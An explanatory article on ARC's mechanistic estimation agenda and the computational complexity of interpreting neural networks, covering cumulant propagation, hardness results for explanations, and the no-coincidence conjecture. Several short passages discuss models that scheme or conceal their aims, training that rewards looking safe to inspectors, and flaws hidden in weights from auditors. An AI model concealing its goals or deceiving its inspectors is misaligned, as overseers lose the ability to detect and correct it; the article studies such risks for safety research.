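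Rare behaviour is harder to account for. If a hidden rule raises the loss by 1 on one input in a billion, it raises the average loss by only a billionth, so an explanation can omit the rule and still estimate the average loss very accurately. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant raises a similar worry about scheming, in which a model conceals its real aims. The worry is that an explanation of limited length would have to cover scheming, even though scheming doesn't affect the model's performance, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect it either. Estimating the probability of the dangerous event directly would be more useful than estimating the loss, but someone would have to specify the event first.

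### What a person would learn

ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations. An algorithm would use them to produce estimates, and an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC accepts that its approach, though ambitious and mechanistic, may not count as interpretability.

Christiano describes an explanation of a chess program that could be used to predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. The explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess. It would also contain no statement that the program had stopped trying to win, but the predicted chance of winning would drop in games where it had. That may be enough for monitoring the program, though the explanation would be no more useful than the weights to someone who wants to learn how the program plays.

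Readers don't need to understand the explanation behind a compact proof or a mechanistic estimate, but the proof is safer because a mistake in its explanation can only lower the bound. A wrong explanation can make a mechanistic estimate too high or too low, and ARC's principle doesn't require the estimation procedure to check the explanation's claims. ARC thinks this is acceptable if a reliable algorithm writes the explanation while observing the training. Readers would then have to trust that algorithm, which a proof would not require.

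### Trained weights and real data

Cumulant propagation works for wide random networks because the sum of many small contributions is approximately normally distributed, but training can change the weights so that this no longer holds. In the earlier example with 100 copies of a difference, the estimate was off by about 0.05%. If training moved all the weight onto one copy, the estimate would again be 17% too high, however wide the network was.

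Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they trained small networks to imitate random ones by running gradient descent on the estimated loss, without samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimation method has good guarantees only for random weights. They suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a part that can be treated as random.

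ARC has tried a simpler case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It doesn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work there, because the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest. Its partial solution records extra information about the network during training and supplies that information as the explanation. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress but no complete algorithm. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving learned structure, and that continued failure on toy examples would be a major warning sign.

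Real data present a different problem, because analysing a model's weights cannot reveal how often people ask it for homework help. ARC proposes learning about the inputs from samples but analysing the model mechanistically. It treats the two differently because training may have selected the model for looking good, or even for deceiving people, whereas nothing has selected the data for that purpose.

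This division can also make better use of the data. Suppose inputs come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which is really 0, and a network outputs 1 when its input is above 2 and 0 otherwise. The true average output is 2.3%. If we average the network's outputs on 100 sampled inputs, we typically miss by 1.5 percentage points. If we instead use those inputs only to estimate the curve's mean, and then calculate the average output from the curve's formula, we typically miss by 0.5 percentage points.

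The improvement depends on knowing that the data follow a bell curve. Nobody has a formula like that for the messages people send to a chatbot. Christiano expects a learned model will have to describe such inputs, so the estimate would also depend on how well that model generalises to new inputs.

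## Whether an explanation must exist and can be found

ARC's estimation methods take an explanation of the network as input, so they depend on three claims: that such an explanation exists, that it is short, and that somebody can find it in a reasonable time.

A network with finitely many possible inputs always has a complete description, because a table can list its output for each one. A computer can fill in the table by running the network on every input, so the problem is decidable, unlike the problem of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer in every case. The obstacle is the time this can take. For a network with 100 on/off inputs, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and a computer that ran the network a billion billion times a second would need about 40,000 years to fill it in.

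A short description can be just as impractical. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fit into a short program that determines every weight. But running this program means repeating the training, and reading it doesn't show how the network chooses a move. ARC suggests that a usable explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

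### Easy questions and hard ones

Computer scientists classify questions by how fast the number of steps needed to answer them grows with the size of the problem, n. They regard a question as tractable if the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and they call the class of such questions P. Trying every combination of n on/off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

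A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The question of whether changing at most k features can alter a network's answer is in NP, because the changed input is the certificate. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the network's answer, whatever values the other features have. The question of whether a given set is a sufficient reason is in coNP, because the certificate for a "no" is an input that has the same values for that set but gets a different answer.

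Deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists seems even harder, because even after someone proposes a set of features, every counterexample to it must still be ruled out. Questions of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. The class #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many settings of the free features lead to "yes".

The hardest problems in a class are called complete, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for all the others. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved it. The results below rely on assumptions of this kind.

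Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, classified these four questions for three kinds of model with on/off inputs. A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case of decision diagrams. A perceptron is a single weighted sum with a threshold, and a multilayer network adds layers of ReLU neurons between the inputs and the threshold.

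| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many settings of the free features give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

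Explanations of perceptrons are mostly easy to compute because each feature contributes separately to the score. Suppose a perceptron answers "yes" when 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 4 is at least 0. At (1, 1, 1) the score is 2. Switching off x₁ lowers the score the most, to −1, so one change is enough to flip the answer. A smallest sufficient reason is {x₁, x₂}, which a computer can find, as for additive models, by freeing the features with the smallest effect first.

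For a perceptron, counting feature combinations is hard only when the weights have many digits. With 100 features and whole-number weights from 1 to 10, a computer can go through the features one by one and record how many combinations reach each total from 0 to 1,000. This takes about 100,000 steps, while checking every combination separately would take 2¹⁰⁰.

Barceló and colleagues count one class of models as more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is computationally easier to answer for that class. They don't claim that this captures human understanding. Most of these questions can be answered quickly for a perceptron with 10,000 weights, even if a reader can't make sense of it. The ranking also depends on the question, since decision diagrams rank above perceptrons for counting but below them for finding a smallest sufficient reason.

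### Turning a map into a network

Barceló and colleagues prove that the first question is hard for multilayer networks by a reduction from vertex cover, a problem known to be NP-complete. They turn each instance of vertex cover into a question about a network.

Imagine a museum that wants to post at most k guards at its junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Take four junctions in a row, A, B, C and D, joined by three corridors. Each junction gets a switch, which is 1 if a guard stands there, and each corridor gets a neuron:

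u₁ = ReLU(1 − A − B), u₂ = ReLU(1 − B − C), u₃ = ReLU(1 − C − D)

A neuron's value is 1 if its corridor has no guard and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" if 0.5 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃ is positive.

With no guards, the score is −2.5 and the answer is "no". A guard at B alone leaves the last corridor unwatched, so the score is −0.5 and the answer is still "no". With guards at B and C, the score is 0.5 and the answer is "yes". No single guard can watch all three corridors, so the smallest change that alters the answer is two switches, which is also the smallest number of guards needed to watch every corridor.

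The same construction works for any map, and the network is about as large as the map. A program that could quickly find the smallest change for any network could therefore quickly find the fewest guards for any museum, and so quickly solve any problem in NP. Barceló and colleagues use a more general construction, which turns any logical formula into a ReLU network.

This argument needs only one hidden layer, so the classes in the table can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification to show that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Their result assumes that the weights have few digits and that certain complexity classes differ, as experts expect.

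### Circuits, shares and votes

The same difficulty arises for circuits. Suppose a ReLU network computes a logical formula, and a proposed circuit leaves out the last neuron, so its output is always 0. This circuit agrees with the network on every input exactly when the formula is never true. Deciding whether a formula is never true is coNP-complete, so even checking whether a proposed circuit matches the network on all inputs is hard in general.

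Finding an explanation is no easier. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports proofs that understanding a neural circuit stays hard after many practical obstacles are removed, and that approximate solutions are also intractable. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies complexity theory to the queries interpretability researchers make about circuits. These researchers have mostly designed and tested search heuristics without knowing how hard the underlying problems are.

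Computing exact Shapley values is at least as hard as counting the inputs on which a network outputs 1. If features are independent and each is on half the time, a feature's Shapley value is its share of the difference between the current output and the average output. Suppose a network with 20 on/off features always outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 1 on the current input and the Shapley values add up to 0.25, the average output is 0.75, so 786,432 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs give 1. This kind of counting is #P-complete, so a fast algorithm for exact Shapley values would also solve a #P-complete problem quickly.

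Barceló and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can estimate the count for a perceptron to within any chosen percentage of its true value, but that no fast algorithm can do this for multilayer networks under standard assumptions. Such an estimate would have to distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1, which sampling can't do because it almost always misses such rare inputs.

Combining simple models can produce a model that is hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote. For a single decision tree, all but one of the questions in the table are in P, and so is computing exact Shapley values. For ensembles of trees, all of them are hard, even if each tree is tiny.

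For linear models, an ensemble of two is enough. Suppose one model accepts a set of loans if their total is at least 105, the other accepts it if the total is at most 105, and the ensemble accepts a set only if both models do. With loans of 31, 47, 58 and 75, it accepts only the set of 47 and 58, which totals 105. Finding a set with an exact total is NP-complete when there are many loans and the amounts have many digits.

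By contrast, a computer can still find several kinds of explanation for an ensemble of a few trees. Three trees with 100 end points each have at most a million combinations, and a computer can check them all. With 100 such trees there can be as many as 100¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to check.

For additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, the difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient reason depends on what values the features can take. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each feature has only a few possible values, the search takes polynomial time, because a computer can try every value of each function separately. If features vary continuously and each function is a neural network, the task becomes hard, because even finding the lowest value of one function can be hard. The method for additive networks in the section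 on sufficient reasons needed a verifier for this step.

The difficulty of computing Shapley values also depends on whether the model outputs a score or a decision. When an additive model outputs a score, a feature's Shapley value is its function's value for the current input minus that function's average, which is easy to compute if the average is. A decision depends on whether the sum of all the functions passes a threshold, so each feature's contribution can't be computed separately. Computing Shapley values is then #P-complete for every type of additive model that Bassan and colleagues studied. A bank may therefore be able to compute exact Shapley values for a credit score but not for the rejection based on it.

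### Properties hidden in the weights

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's weights can hide a property from any inspector with a realistic amount of computing time.

ARC accepts this limit for finished weights, but argues that someone who observes training may see more. It plans to record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the network. This could help a developer, but not an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights. The observer must also recognise new structure as it appears. Nanda and colleagues could follow the waves the network uses for modular addition as they formed, but only after working out the algorithm from the finished network.

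### When a coincidence needs a reason

None of this shows whether short explanations exist. ARC's belief that they do comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, the excess would be more than 30 times the typical random variation, and mathematicians would look for an explanation. The reason need not be a proof. Among the primes below a given number, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they have proved this tendency only under assumptions stronger than the Riemann hypothesis.

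The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this as a precise conjecture about logic circuits, which are networks of simple gates that operate on bits. They are unrelated to the circuits that researchers look for inside neural networks. A logic circuit is reversible if each gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs.

Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

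1. For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

ARC suggests generating circuits with n² layers of n gates, wired at random. Each gate is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible gates with three inputs and three outputs.

Property P is surprising because a random circuit should behave much like a random shuffle of all the possible strings of bits. Of the inputs, 2²ⁿ end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. If we treat these chances as independent, the probability that it never happens is

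(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about 1,024 inputs should break property P, and the chance that none does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Even among all the circuits ARC's recipe can produce for n = 20, we shouldn't expect one to have the property by luck, because there are at most about 2^231,000 different circuits and the chance for each is about 2^(−1,513,000).

For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns n final zeros into n final ones, and the advice could include this fact. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P has some such structure that a short advice string can reveal.

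### Why 99% instead of 100%

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false. To see the connection, take any logic circuit D with n inputs and one output. Build a reversible circuit that copies its input, except that it flips the last n bits whenever D outputs 0 on the first n. An input that ends in n zeros then breaks the property exactly when D outputs 1. The new circuit therefore has property P if and only if D never outputs 1, and checking this is coNP-complete. (ARC's footnote has this condition the wrong way round.)

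The 99% version requires much less. V only has to detect structure that might produce the property, and most random circuits have none. A circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V will probably have to accept all circuits of this kind, including those without P, because the ones with P may have no other structure to detect. Acceptance therefore indicates unusual structure but doesn't prove that the circuit has P.

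ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But many natural ways of generating random circuits mostly produce circuits whose output is constant, so the property isn't surprising. V could also have succeeded by running the circuit on a few inputs, without any explanation.

The evidence for the conjecture is limited. According to Eric Neyman of ARC, small circuits with property P turned out to have very obvious structure, but nobody knows whether this holds for larger circuits. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC also reports proving a similar principle. If a random-looking network of points has far more triangles than expected by chance, an algorithm without enough time to count them can use a short piece of advice to identify the reason. The result extends to permanents, which are sums over all the ways of pairing the rows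 of a table with its columns. Computing a permanent exactly is #P-hard, so a quantity can be hard to compute even though every extremely unlikely value has a short explanation. ARC judged these cases too simple to provide much evidence about circuits in general.

### The case for findable explanations

The conjecture requires that V can check the advice quickly, but not that anyone can find it quickly. In vertex cover, likewise, a list of guards is easy to check but may be very hard to find.

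Paul Christiano thinks the gap may be smaller for explanations. In a talk on 31 August, *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) proposed a formal version of the claim that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and presented preliminary work on explaining simple computational systems. He drew on the history of mathematics to argue that explanations might always exist and be efficiently discoverable. He thinks finding them for complex behaviour in neural networks would be one of the most important contributions mathematics could make to AI safety.

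History gives this argument some support, because mathematicians have often found reasons for patterns that first looked like accidents. But these cases are a biased sample, because mathematicians choose problems that look promising, and patterns that nobody could explain attract less attention. Some explanations also took centuries to find, which is hard to reconcile with "efficiently" unless AI systems can speed up the search.

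### Objections to the conjecture

An ARC researcher concedes in the same discussion that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic there points out that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that the behaviour of many simple programs can be found only by running them. The same may be true of surprising circuits.

ARC replies that a reason doesn't have to be a proof, and that most unexplained facts aren't surprising. Hilton notes that if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility, and each possibility has a 1% chance of occurring, about 10 of the 1,024 possibilities should occur by chance, and none of them needs a reason. The conjecture covers only events so unlikely that even a search through every circuit should find none by chance. The critic is unconvinced and expects any system of heuristic reasoning to have blind spots, as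 systems of proof do.

A proof may never settle this dispute. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. A counterexample would also be hard to exhibit, because a proof that a particular family of circuits had the property could serve as the advice. Neyman answers that an indirect argument might still refute the conjecture without identifying such a family.

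*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, with one plausible extra assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Anyone who accepts the assumption but doubts the stronger versions therefore has to doubt the weak one too.

Even if the principle fails in general, that might not matter for neural networks. The research note *refuting NCP* predicts that the principle holds for many "squishy" systems, roughly those that can be compressed, but not all. Trained networks could well be squishy. One participant in ARC's discussion sketches a version of the principle for transformers. V receives a transformer, and if the transformer predicts a certain kind of text well, there is some advice that V accepts. For 99% of transformers, V accepts no advice.

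Even if that version were true, the explanation might be disappointing. Another participant asks whether describing a language model as a compressed lookup table that interpolates between its entries would count as an explanation. ARC replies that its explanations would include learned regularities, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Most of a language model's accuracy may come from such regularities, so an explanation of its low loss could be mainly a long list of them.

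### From the worst case to trained networks

The hardness theorems rule out a program that answers these questions exactly and quickly for every network. They don't show that any particular network is hard to explain, and the networks in the proofs are artificial. Somebody chose the museum network's weights to encode a map, rather than fitting them to examples with gradient descent.

NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. Barceló and colleagues mention that solving vertex cover takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the map, where k is the number of guards. For 10 guards and a million corridors, that is roughly a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Checking a sufficient reason is also hard in the worst case, but the verifier described earlier proved that some sets were sufficient in two large, specially trained networks.

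No theorem shows that trained networks are easy to explain either, and the evidence from small examples is mixed. Researchers have explained a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 in great detail, but they have not done the same for ARC's network with 432 weights. The worst case is also a realistic concern if a supplier wants to hide a flaw, or if training rewards a model for looking safe to its inspectors.

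Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case, and call for research into which properties of a model determine the difficulty in practice. In an ensemble of trees, one such property is the number of trees. For a verifier, it may be the number of ReLUs it has to split on, regardless of how large the rest of the network is.
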